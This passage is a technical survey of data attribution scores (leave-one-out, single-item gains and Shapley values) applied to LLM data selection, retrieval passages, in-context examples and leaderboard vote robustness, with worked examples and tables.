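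They first chose between 500 and 5,000 images from pools of 5,000 to train small networks. Networks trained on the images with the best individual influence estimates had a higher test loss than networks trained on random images. On MNIST, the small selections came mostly from a few classes, so they included few images from the others. Selections made with the pair scores were as varied as random ones and gave the lowest test loss. The parameter correction improved on the individual estimates but still did worse than random selection at most sizes.

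The larger experiment used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instruction-following examples. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 13,534 random examples and used the fine-tuned model to calculate the scores. For each of seven target tasks, they chose another 13,534 examples, 5% of the pool, and fine-tuned the original model on those alone. They compared the pair scores with individual influence estimates and three other methods. LESS selects examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of the target task, while RDS+ and NV-Embed select examples whose text representations are similar to those of the target task.

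| Selection method | GSM8K (maths) | AQuA (maths) | HellaSwag (common sense) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven tasks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 | – |
| Individual influence estimates | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 31 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 23 |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 109 |
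| Influence with pair scores | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 | 31 |

Individual influence estimates did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, although one of those differences was small compared with the variation between seeds. Adding the pair scores beat random selection on all seven tasks and gave the best result on five. It took only about 50 extra seconds per task, because both methods use the same stored gradients. On GSM8K, the two methods based on text similarity did better. Heo and colleagues suggest that finding near-identical texts works well there because the problems are all short pieces of elementary arithmetic.

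The two influence methods differ only in the quadratic terms, so comparing them isolates the effect of those terms. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding redundancy, because the third term also penalizes examples with unusually large effects, which may be outliers. The mix of classes in the MNIST selections is better evidence that redundancy matters.

The language-model results are also evidence about a selection rule, not about the accuracy of its predictions. The expansion describes small additions to the set of 13,534 random examples, but the additions here were as large as that set. The final models were then trained without the random examples, a setting that neither the individual estimates nor the pair scores described.

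### Gains measured from a partly trained model

Selection methods for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, can measure an example's effect by training on it. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) start from a checkpoint, the saved state of a partly trained model. To judge an example, they train the checkpoint on that example alone and measure the model's loss on a set of reference tasks. For a pair, they train on one example and then the other, and record how far the reference loss falls. Their notation applies the training procedure once to each example, which suggests one update per example, but the definition doesn't fix the number of steps.

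The individual score is therefore a single-item gain, with the checkpoint as the starting model. Here v(∅) is minus the checkpoint's reference loss, so the empty context means no further data. Relative to the whole training run, the context contains everything the model has already been trained on. An example that repeats this material will tend to have a small gain, because the checkpoint has little left to learn from it. But two new examples that teach the same thing can both have large gains, and selecting by gain would then pick both.

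For ordinary gradient descent with step size η, we can calculate the interaction that the individual gains miss. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two examples' losses at the checkpoint, H₂ the Hessian of the second example's loss, and H_ref the Hessian of the reference loss. To second order, the gain from both examples minus the sum of their individual gains is

−η² [∇L(ref)ᵀH₂g₁ + g₁ᵀH_ref g₂]

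The first part arises because training on the first example changes the gradient of the second. If the two are near-duplicates, the model has already learned some of what it would learn from the second. The other part comes from the curvature of the reference loss and has the same form as κ, with plain gradients in place of uᵢ.

Individual gains are proportional to η and interactions to η², so when steps are small, two examples look almost independent. But a group of k examples has k individual gains and k(k−1)/2 interactions. If most interactions have the same sign, their total relative to the gains grows roughly in proportion to kη. Yu and colleagues found that selection by individual scores and selection by group effects diverged after about a hundred examples, fewer than modern pretraining uses in one batch.

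Individual gains also don't account for how later training changes an example's effect. In the one-parameter model of training, each later step multiplies an earlier change by 1 − ηh, so a large immediate gain may almost disappear by the end of the run.

### Choosing pretraining data by group

To see how much this matters, Yu and colleagues compared methods for selecting 20% of the available data over the last 100 steps of a pretraining run. One method built the group greedily, each time adding the example that most improved it. This improved performance nearly twice as much as selecting by individual scores. They treat the result as an upper bound, but the real gap may be larger because greedy selection doesn't always find the best group, as the regression examples with removals showed.

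Measuring group effects by training is far too slow for a full pretraining corpus. Yu and colleagues instead train a smaller model to predict them. It converts each text into a list of numbers, h, from which it predicts an individual score, s. For texts 1 and 2, the predicted effect of the pair is

s₁ + α(1 − sim(h₁, h₂)/β) s₂

where sim is the similarity of the two lists, from −1 to 1, and training adjusts α and β from starting values of 1. At those starting values, the second text adds nothing if its list points in the same direction as the first, its full score if the two are unrelated, and twice its score if they point in opposite directions.

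The smaller model learned from 80,000 measured pairs. Most randomly paired texts are barely related, so Yu and colleagues then measured more pairs with extreme predicted scores and similarities, which made the predictions more accurate. They divided the corpus into 10,000 clusters and selected pretraining data separately within each one. Similarities between clusters were close to zero, so selecting separately ignored few important interactions.

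The predictions captured redundancy well but often missed strong complementarity. In one complementary pair that the model did identify, one text solved an equation using a greatest common divisor and the other defined the term. A formula based on similarity may handle such pairs poorly because complementary texts can be similar, as these two are, or have little in common.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on DataComp-LM, a benchmark for choosing pretraining data from a corpus that has already been extensively filtered and deduplicated. The table gives average accuracy on 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing.

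| Model size and training data | Random selection | Individual scores | Group method | Share of total compute spent on group selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million parameters, 32.8 billion tokens | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.235 | 12.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 28.0 billion tokens | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0.307 | 6.7% |

For the smaller model, leaving out the similarity term reduced the group method's accuracy from 0.235 to 0.227, which removed about a third of its improvement over random selection. For the larger model, the group method's advantage over individual scores was only 0.004, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of variation between training runs. The smaller model improved most on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic, but did no better than with random selection on questions about world knowledge.

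The later version of the work, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025), adds a third setting with a model of about 3 billion parameters. It reports improvements of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection, nearly twice those of the best methods that score examples individually. At best, the model reached the same performance with 1.75 times fewer training tokens, or about 57% as many. If selection added 14% to the pretraining compute, as it did in the 412-million-parameter experiment, the total would be about 71% of the original compute.

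## Passages and examples in a language model's prompt

A search system often adds relevant documents to a language model's prompt before the model answers a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The items here are the passages in the prompt. Removing one means deleting its text and running the model again, so neither score requires retraining. If the outcome is the probability the model gives to a fixed answer, there is no seed noise either. The empty context is the prompt with the question and no passages, so it doesn't need a stand-in.

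### Scoring passages by the probability of an answer

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage as the change in the log-probability of the model's original answer. Let a be the answer that the model wrote with all the passages present, and let

v(S) = log p(a | question, passages in S)

The single-item gain can use the same utility. It compares the prompt containing only passage i with the prompt containing no passages.

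With natural logarithms, a score of 2.30 means the passage makes the answer ten times as likely. The probabilities with and without the passage are both for this same answer, even if the model would write something else without the passage. A positive score means the passage made this answer more likely, whether or not the answer is correct, so a passage that misled the model can have the highest score.

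Both scores again need almost the same number of runs, but the leave-one-out runs are longer. With 20 passages of equal length, the 20 leave-one-out prompts contain 380 passages in total, while the 20 single-item prompts contain 20.

Two invented cases show what each score measures. In the first, two passages state the same fact. In the second, the answer requires both passages. For example, one names a film's director and the other gives that director's birthplace.

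| Case | Probability with neither | With either one | With both | Single-item gain | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2.20 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| Needed together | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.01 | 1.10 |

As in the earlier two-item games, the Shapley values are almost equal, and only the leave-one-out score and the single-item gain distinguish the cases. The leave-one-out score minus the gain measures interaction, and it is −2.18 for the first pair and +1.83 for the second.

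The sign of this difference can depend on the scale. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.01 with neither passage, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.50 with both. In log-probability, the gain is 2.30 and the leave-one-out score is 1.61, so the passages look redundant. In probability, the gain is 0.09 and the leave-one-out score is 0.40, so they look complementary. Log-probability is suited to asking how many times more likely an answer becomes, and probability to asking how often the model would give it.

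Repeated facts are common in real prompts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 48 questions about long documents in which the same fact appears on more than one page. For about half of these questions, a search that returned five pages found both the page marked as the source and another page with the same fact. In a second dataset, with 15 candidate passages per prompt, at least two candidates supported the same fact for 102 of 196 questions.

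Repeating a fact can change the answer's probability. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that repetition may reinforce a correct answer or clarify a weakly phrased passage, but may also crowd out other evidence or inflate the model's confidence. A second copy can therefore have a leave-one-out score well above zero, or below it.

### Fewer and shorter runs

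Scoring every sentence in a long prompt can take far more computation than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation with three techniques, which can be combined.

The first is caching. A typical language model reads from left to right, so its internal results for each word depend only on the text before it. After deleting passage i, one can reuse the stored results for everything up to that point and recompute only the rest. For 20 passages, this cuts the number of passages processed from 380 to 190. In practice the speedup was about 1.6 times instead of 2, and the scores were the same apart from rounding errors.

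The second technique scores large pieces of text before small ones. To score the sentences in ten paragraphs, one can first delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the largest effects, and then score only the sentences in those two. This works when the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the effect and the sum had a correlation of 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Most paragraphs in HotpotQA are irrelevant, so the high correlation probably comes mainly from the few paragraphs with large effects.

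This assumption fails when the prompt contains duplicates. If two sentences in one paragraph are the passages from the first invented case, their scores sum to 0.04, but deleting the paragraph lowers the log-probability by 2.22, so the method would rightly keep it. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score too low to keep. If the method keeps only one of these paragraphs, the score of its sentence rises from 0.02 to 2.20 in the shortened prompt. The new score is a poor estimate of the original leave-one-out score, but a better guide to what the sentence contributes.

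The third technique uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. The small model's scores can also help select which passages to rescore with the large model. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large scores for the large model.

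Together, these techniques made scoring more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how well each method found the passages with unusually large exact scores. Their tests are therefore good evidence that leave-one-out can take little compute, but they do not show whether leave-one-out finds every passage that supports an answer.

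### Estimating all the scores from random probes

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the leave-one-out scores of every token (a word or part of a word) in a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Let wᵢ be how strongly token i is suppressed, from 0 for fully present to 1 for deleted, and let φ be the outcome. The outcome without token i is then

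φ(without i) = φ(full prompt) + φᵢ + ½φᵢᵢ + …

where φᵢ and φᵢᵢ are the first and second derivatives of φ with respect to wᵢ, taken at the full prompt. One backward pass through the model gives φᵢ for every token. Stopping there would be the counterpart of an influence estimate, with the same weakness when the slope changes between the full prompt and the deletion.

To add the second derivatives, one can give each token j a random sign gⱼ, either +1 or −1. A single calculation then gives Σⱼφᵢⱼgⱼ for every token i at once, where φᵢⱼ measures how tokens i and j interact. Multiplying this by gᵢ gives

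φᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ φᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ

The second part averages to zero over random signs, so averaging repeated calculations gives an estimate of φᵢᵢ. The noise comes entirely from the token's interactions with other tokens. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs to estimate the higher derivatives in a similar way. They also find the tokens with the noisiest estimates and score those exactly by deleting them one at a time.

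With 99% probability, every estimate has an error of at most the order of ε after a number of calls on the order of

√log(1/ε) / ε

or n, if that is smaller. For ε = 0.01 the expression equals about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. The true number also depends on a constant factor, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it calculates several derivatives. For a prompt with 20 passages, 21 direct runs are hard to beat. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, apart from the constant, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can guarantee this accuracy with fewer calls.

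The guarantee requires the model to be stable, meaning that for any number B, the combined size of the order-r terms in the expansion is at most a constant divided by Bʳ, where the constant does not grow with prompt length. High-order terms then shrink very quickly, and only a limited number of tokens can have large first-order effects. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the terms shrank in a way consistent with this assumption, and the method also worked on a small retrieval task. Larger models and longer prompts could behave differently.

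Partial deletion also needs a definition, because half a word has no natural meaning in a prompt. Liaw and colleagues gradually reduce the attention that the model can pay to a token, and warn that other choices may not be stable. This may differ from deleting the token's text, since deletion shifts the tokens after it.

### Pruning a prompt that contains copies

The scores can be used to shorten a prompt by removing the sentences that matter least. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with about 3 million parameters to estimate how useful any set of sentences is for answering a question. Their method estimates each sentence's Shapley value from 50 random orders and keeps the sentences with the highest values.

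They then replaced the Shapley values with leave-one-out scores and left the network unchanged. The table shows the probability that a sentence that people marked as supporting the answer ranked above one they didn't.

| Test data | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Time for Shapley values | Time for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.784 | 0.779 | 1.9 s | 0.8 s |
| MS MARCO, full | 0.773 | 0.773 | 89.6 s | 47.2 s |
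| MS MARCO, smaller sample | 0.720 | 0.718 | 72.8 s | 66.6 s |

The two rules were almost equally accurate, and leave-one-out took about half the time in the first two tests. Any bias in the comparison would favour Shapley values, because Chen and colleagues had trained the network to give supporting sentences higher Shapley values than distractors. In another test, they hid five relevant sentences in a long text and checked how often pruning kept all five. Leave-one-out kept all five in 68.5% of cases on average, compared with 65.5% for Shapley values from 50 orders and 68.7% from 500.

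Leave-one-out failed when Chen and colleagues added duplicates. They wrote ten sentences for a question about the current dose of a painkiller and who had issued it. Two sentences gave the new dose, and two named the medical officer responsible.

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The dose is now 8 mg (two sentences) | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
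| Gu Ning issued the change (two sentences) | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The old manual gives a dose of 5 mg | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Four irrelevant sentences | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out scores the sentences that answer the question no higher than a notice about hallway lights. The five sentences with the highest Shapley values include all the relevant ones. But Shapley values do not solve the problem of choosing a small set. The top three sentences are the cancelled rule and both statements of the dose, so keeping only those would lose the officer's name. Recomputing the scores after each removal, as in linear regression, would help avoid this kind of mistake.

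### Dividing credit between overlapping sources

Search companies may want to pay publishers whose pages contribute to an answer. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) note in *MaxShapley* that leave-one-out scores would give overlapping evidence too little credit and might not add up to the total.

Their method starts by having a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. Let vᵢⱼ be the rating of source i for point j, and wⱼ the importance of that point. The utility counts only the best source for each point:

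v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × (highest vᵢⱼ among the sources in S)

The points contribute separately, so one can calculate the Shapley values for each point and add them. Suppose three sources have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for one point with a weight of 1. All three cover the part of the scale from 0 to 0.3, so they share it equally and receive 0.1 each. The first two share the part from 0.3 to 0.6 and receive another 0.15 each. Only the first covers the part from 0.6 to 0.9, so it receives all 0.3.

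| Rating of the source | Single-item gain | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.90 |

Almost all the computation goes into producing the ratings, since calculating the Shapley values from them takes little more than sorting. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each take several facts to answer, Patel and colleagues used about 5% as many tokens as an exact Shapley calculation with a new answer generated and graded for every subset. The overlap between the sources they credited and the sources that people had marked as relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

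This utility accounts for redundancy but cannot represent two passages that support a point only together. In the second invented case, each passage alone does little for the answer, and the higher of their two low ratings is still low. A language model might rate each passage as partial support, but the total for the point could never exceed the higher rating.

Sharing credit also rewards copying. If two publishers support a point equally well, each receives half the credit. If one adds a copy of its page under another name, its share rises to two thirds. Leave-one-out scores would not reward the copy, but they would give both publishers a score of zero even without it.

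### Answers the model already knows

A passage can score near zero even if no other passage repeats it, because the model may have learned the fact in training. Deleting the passage from the prompt leaves that knowledge in the model's parameters. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.90 with no passages, 0.91 with either of two passages and 0.92 with both. Each passage then has a single-item gain and a leave-one-out score of 0.01.

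Checking v(∅) helps to explain a score close to zero. If the answer is already likely without passages, no passage could have raised its probability much. But v(∅) doesn't show whether a particular passage supports the answer, since an irrelevant one would also score close to zero. A system that discards low-scoring passages could discard the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on documents that contained some of the relevant facts. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity came with six text segments, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents they kept out of fine-tuning.

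They compared four methods on three models: AttriBoT; ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to the effects of random deletions; TracLLM, which searches long prompts for influential segments; and TokenShapley. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for tokens by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier predicts the next word of the answer by a vote among tokens that follow similar text in the prompt.

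Before fine-tuning, Trinh and colleagues measured the share of the accuracy gain from all six segments that the highest-ranked segment could recover alone, and the share that disappeared without it. These are the segment's single-item gain and leave-one-out score, each divided by the total improvement, with accuracy as the utility. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, suggest strong redundancy.

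| Method that chose the segment | Recovered by the segment alone | Lost when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 56% | 7% |
| ContextCite | 57% | 7% |
| TokenShapley | 62% | 5% |
| TracLLM | 86% | 25% |

This is not surprising, because Trinh and colleagues had selected all six segments for their relevance to the same question. Someone who looked only at the loss from removal would conclude that the best segment hardly matters.

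After fine-tuning, scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed little. All four methods ranked the segments differently than before. Agreement between each method's old and new rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means the same order and two unrelated orders of six segments would average about 0.32. Near-ties between segments that contain similar information may explain part of this change.

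Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which segments contained knowledge from fine-tuning. Their rules treated a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can also mean that a segment is irrelevant or that another segment repeats it, so one number per segment may not be enough for this task.

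They argue that a faithful method should give a supporting segment the same score whether or not the model already knows its content. This is reasonable if the score is meant to identify evidence. If it is meant to predict the effect of deleting the text, the score should fall after fine-tuning, because deleting the text then has less effect. MaxShapley's ratings are better suited to identifying evidence, since they depend on what a source states and not on how the answer changes without it.

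### Worked examples

Prompts can also contain worked examples, which are sample questions with answers that show the model how to do a task. The utility is usually accuracy on a separate set of questions, and v(∅) is the accuracy with instructions alone.

One example often gives most of the benefit of several. *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (2023) compared prompts containing seven or eight examples with prompts containing one of them, chosen at random. On most tasks, accuracy with one example was only slightly lower. The examples therefore behave much like duplicates, with large single-item gains and probably small leave-one-out scores. When the researchers could filter out the unhelpful examples for each test question, one example did better than all of them together.

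Examples differ widely in how much they help, which the average does not show. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether a prompt with one example does better than a prompt with none depends heavily on the example. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 was sometimes most accurate with only a few of its examples left, so some of the removed examples had negative leave-one-out scores when they were removed.

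An example with a negative single-item gain can still be useful in a longer prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes an artificial language task in which adding the first few examples lowered accuracy and adding more restored it. The paper suggests that the prompt's unfamiliar format disrupted the model's predictions at first. In such a case, choosing examples by their single-item gains would reject them all, even if a longer prompt would work.

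*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates each example's Shapley value by adding examples to the instructions in random orders. A second version uses Beta Shapley weights that favour short prompts. Xie and colleagues used the scores to choose examples for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tested it on a different kind of data. One test used ordinary yes/no questions as examples and altered versions as test questions. The other used film reviews as examples and sentences from financial news as test data.

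| How the examples were chosen | Altered questions, 16 examples | 32 examples | Financial news, 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 56.8% | 58.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| More weight on short prompts | 57.4% | 57.9% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 53.5% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Random | 56.2% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 56.8% |

Without examples, accuracy was 50.2% on the altered questions and 55.3% on financial news. Leave-one-out beat random choice in three of the four columns but never matched the averaged scores. Xie and colleagues did not include single-item gains, so the table cannot show whether the averaged scores did better because they used many contexts or because they avoided large ones. Schoch and Ji tried a similar idea, and the examples they chose gave stable accuracy across orders and prompt lengths but did worse than random examples.

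### The order of the examples

The order of items in a prompt affects the outcome, but both scores are defined as if only the items' presence mattered. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, traces the observation that order matters to early work on GPT-3, which suggested that the model tends to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) attributes the sensitivity to the models' left-to-right design, in which each example is processed without access to later ones.

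An example's leave-one-out score depends on its position in the prompt, and removing the example also changes the positions of others. Removing the last example makes the one before it the last, which may increase that example's influence on the answers. The change in accuracy then combines the effect of losing one example with the effect of moving another.

*Order Matters* (2025) separates the effects of the order and choice of examples by first giving every set a default order, by label and then alphabetically. It measures sensitivity to order by rearranging one set, and sensitivity to choice by changing the set while applying the same arrangement. A leave-one-out test can similarly keep the remaining examples in their original sequence, but the score then holds only for that sequence.

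Averaging over different orders gives a score for the example itself but takes more computation. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders. Even with a sample of 100 orders, scoring all eight examples by leave-one-out takes 900 evaluations, each covering the whole set of test questions.

Single-item gains take only nine evaluations, because one example has only one order. *Addressing Order Sensitivity* describes a method by Chang and Jia that ranks examples by the accuracy each gives as the only example in the prompt, which is the same as ranking them by gain. Choosing the best examples improved accuracy, but the model remained sensitive to their order. A lone example is also always the last one before the question, where a tendency to repeat recent answers is probably strongest, so part of its gain may come from the model copying its label.

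## Test questions and votes behind a model ranking

Test questions and votes affect only how finished models compare, whereas training examples and prompt passages affect what a model does. We can use the same two scores to find which questions or votes produced a result such as "model A beats model B". Removing one takes very little computation because the models' answers are already recorded.

### An average and a winner

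Suppose A and B answer the same n questions. Let xᵢ be 1 if only A is right on question i, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If the utility is the average of these numbers, with v(∅) = 0, then

leave-one-out score of i = (xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1)

single-item gain of i = xᵢ

where x̄ is the average over all n questions. Both scores rise with xᵢ, so they rank the questions in the same order, as does the Shapley value. They differ mainly in their zero point. When A leads, a question on which the models tie has a slightly negative leave-one-out score, because removing it raises A's average lead.

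The scores disagree much more when the outcome is the winner. The outcome v is then +1 if A is ahead, 0 for a tie or an empty test, and −1 if B is ahead. Suppose that on a 50-question test, only A is right on 13 questions and only B is right on 10.

| Question | Number | Average: leave-one-out | Average: gain | Winner: leave-one-out | Winner: gain | Winner: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
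| Only A right | 13 | 0.019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Only B right | 10 | −0.022 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Same result | 27 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A still leads after any single question is removed, so every leave-one-out score for the winner is zero. The single-item gains show which model each question favours, but they would be the same if A had won by 40 to 10. Removing any three of A's 13 questions produces a tie, and removing any four makes B the winner. There are 715 ways to choose those four, so no particular question is responsible for A's win.

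An item can also be a whole benchmark. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking that combines six benchmarks, two of which, MMLU-Pro and BBH, have a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the top model down to fourth, although the old and new rankings agreed closely overall (0.946, where 1 means the same order). Near-copies in a training set often have leave-one-out scores close to zero, but an average of benchmarks counts each near-copy separately, which gives double weight to whatever they both measure.

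### Turning votes into a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a user's prompt goes to two models and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a score θ and assuming that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

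Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a model that scores 1.1 higher than its opponent wins 75% of the time. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores affect these probabilities, so one model's score stays fixed as a reference. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win for each model, and every other vote as two wins for the preferred model.

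This is a form of logistic regression, so the influence function applies without any changes. For a vote n without a tie, let qₙ be a list with 1 for the first model in the pair, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Let yₙ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let pₙ be the fitted probability of a win. If every vote counts once, the influence estimate of the vote's leave-one-out score for the gap between models a and b is

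(yₙ − pₙ) × cᵀH⁻¹qₙ

where c has 1 for a and −1 for b, and H is the total curvature of the loss. The first factor measures how surprising the vote was. If a strong model beats a weak one, the factor is close to zero and removing the vote changes little. If the strong model loses, the factor is close to −1.

Single-item gains are less useful here. With one vote and no penalty, the winner's score would grow without limit. If a penalty pulls all scores towards zero, every opponent starts with the same score, so beating the weakest model gives the same gain as beating the strongest.

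The earlier example shows why it helps to score votes by the gap instead of the winner. If A and B are the only models, and A wins 13 votes and B wins 10, the gap is log(13/10), or 0.262. Each vote for A has an influence estimate of 1/13 (0.077) and an exact leave-one-out score of 0.080, but its leave-one-out score is zero if the outcome is the winner. Four of these estimates add up to 0.308, which is more than the gap, and removing four votes for A would indeed reverse the order.

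### Searching for a small set that reverses the result

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed this idea for studies in economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They define the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest possible change in a result from dropping at most a given share of the data. Finding it exactly by trying every group of data points that could be dropped would usually take far too long.

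The Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation takes the data points with the largest estimated influence in the chosen direction and adds up their estimates. Rerunning the analysis once without those points gives the exact effect of dropping them. The largest possible effect of dropping that many points must be at least this large.

Broderick and colleagues tested the method on a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to an increase of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant increase of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

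Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. To check whether the top model could change, they compared it with each rival, starting with the closest. For each pair, they estimated the influence of every vote on the gap between the two scores, including votes that involved other models. They then removed the votes that most supported the current order, refit all the scores and checked whether the order had reversed. The same procedure can check the top five or ten, using pairs with one model inside the group and one outside. Checking the top model and the top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

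### Two votes out of 57,477

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one changed which were in the top ten. The votes come from an older public dataset, so these results do not concern today's leading models.

In both of the votes whose removal changed the leader, a GPT-4 version lost to a much lower-ranked model, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which GPT-4 version was originally first, but the one that lost must have been second, because removing a model's losses raises its score. The prompts were a question about how to package Python classes and a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it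 chose GPT-4's both times.

The two votes may well be mistakes, but the search would tend to find upsets even if the votes were generally good. There may be equally odd votes that helped the other model. The two votes are also not necessarily unique. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't use the text of the prompts, so any other vote between the same two models with the same result has exactly the same influence.

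The narrow gap between the leading models explains much of the result. Changing the leader took 38 votes after Huang and colleagues removed every match involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed every match involving the second- to fifth-placed models.

The table gives their results for other leaderboards. The last column uses a ranking based on confidence intervals, in which models can share first place if their intervals overlap.

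| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share of votes | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
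| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

The number in the last column can be smaller than the one for changing the leader, as on Search Arena, because the last column also counts cases where another model joins the leader in first place. Close contests outside AI can be just as sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking of National Basketball Association teams.

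MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain its greater robustness.

But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because MT-bench compares six models and Chatbot Arena's dataset has 64. An average model therefore takes part in a third of the votes on MT-bench and about 3% on Chatbot Arena. Removing 92 votes from MT-bench is equivalent to removing about 8% of an average model's matches, while the 63 votes needed on Chatbot Arena after removing the closest rivals are equivalent to roughly 4%. MT-bench still looks more robust by this measure, but the difference is about twofold instead of 25-fold.

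### Reversals the search can miss

Huang and colleagues confirmed every reversal they report by refitting the Bradley–Terry model without the selected votes. In all nine datasets they tested, including two from sport, removing the votes that the estimates identified changed the leader. The search can still miss a reversal, because summed estimates ignore interactions between votes.

The two-model example shows how this can happen. Suppose A wins 100 votes and B wins 50. Removing 51 of A's votes reverses the order. But each of those votes has an influence estimate of 0.01 and the gap is 0.693, so the sum predicts that a reversal takes 70 votes. Someone who allowed up to 60 removals, and refitted only when the sum predicted a reversal, would wrongly conclude that the ranking was robust. The error is much smaller when removing a few votes is enough to reverse the order, as on Chatbot Arena.

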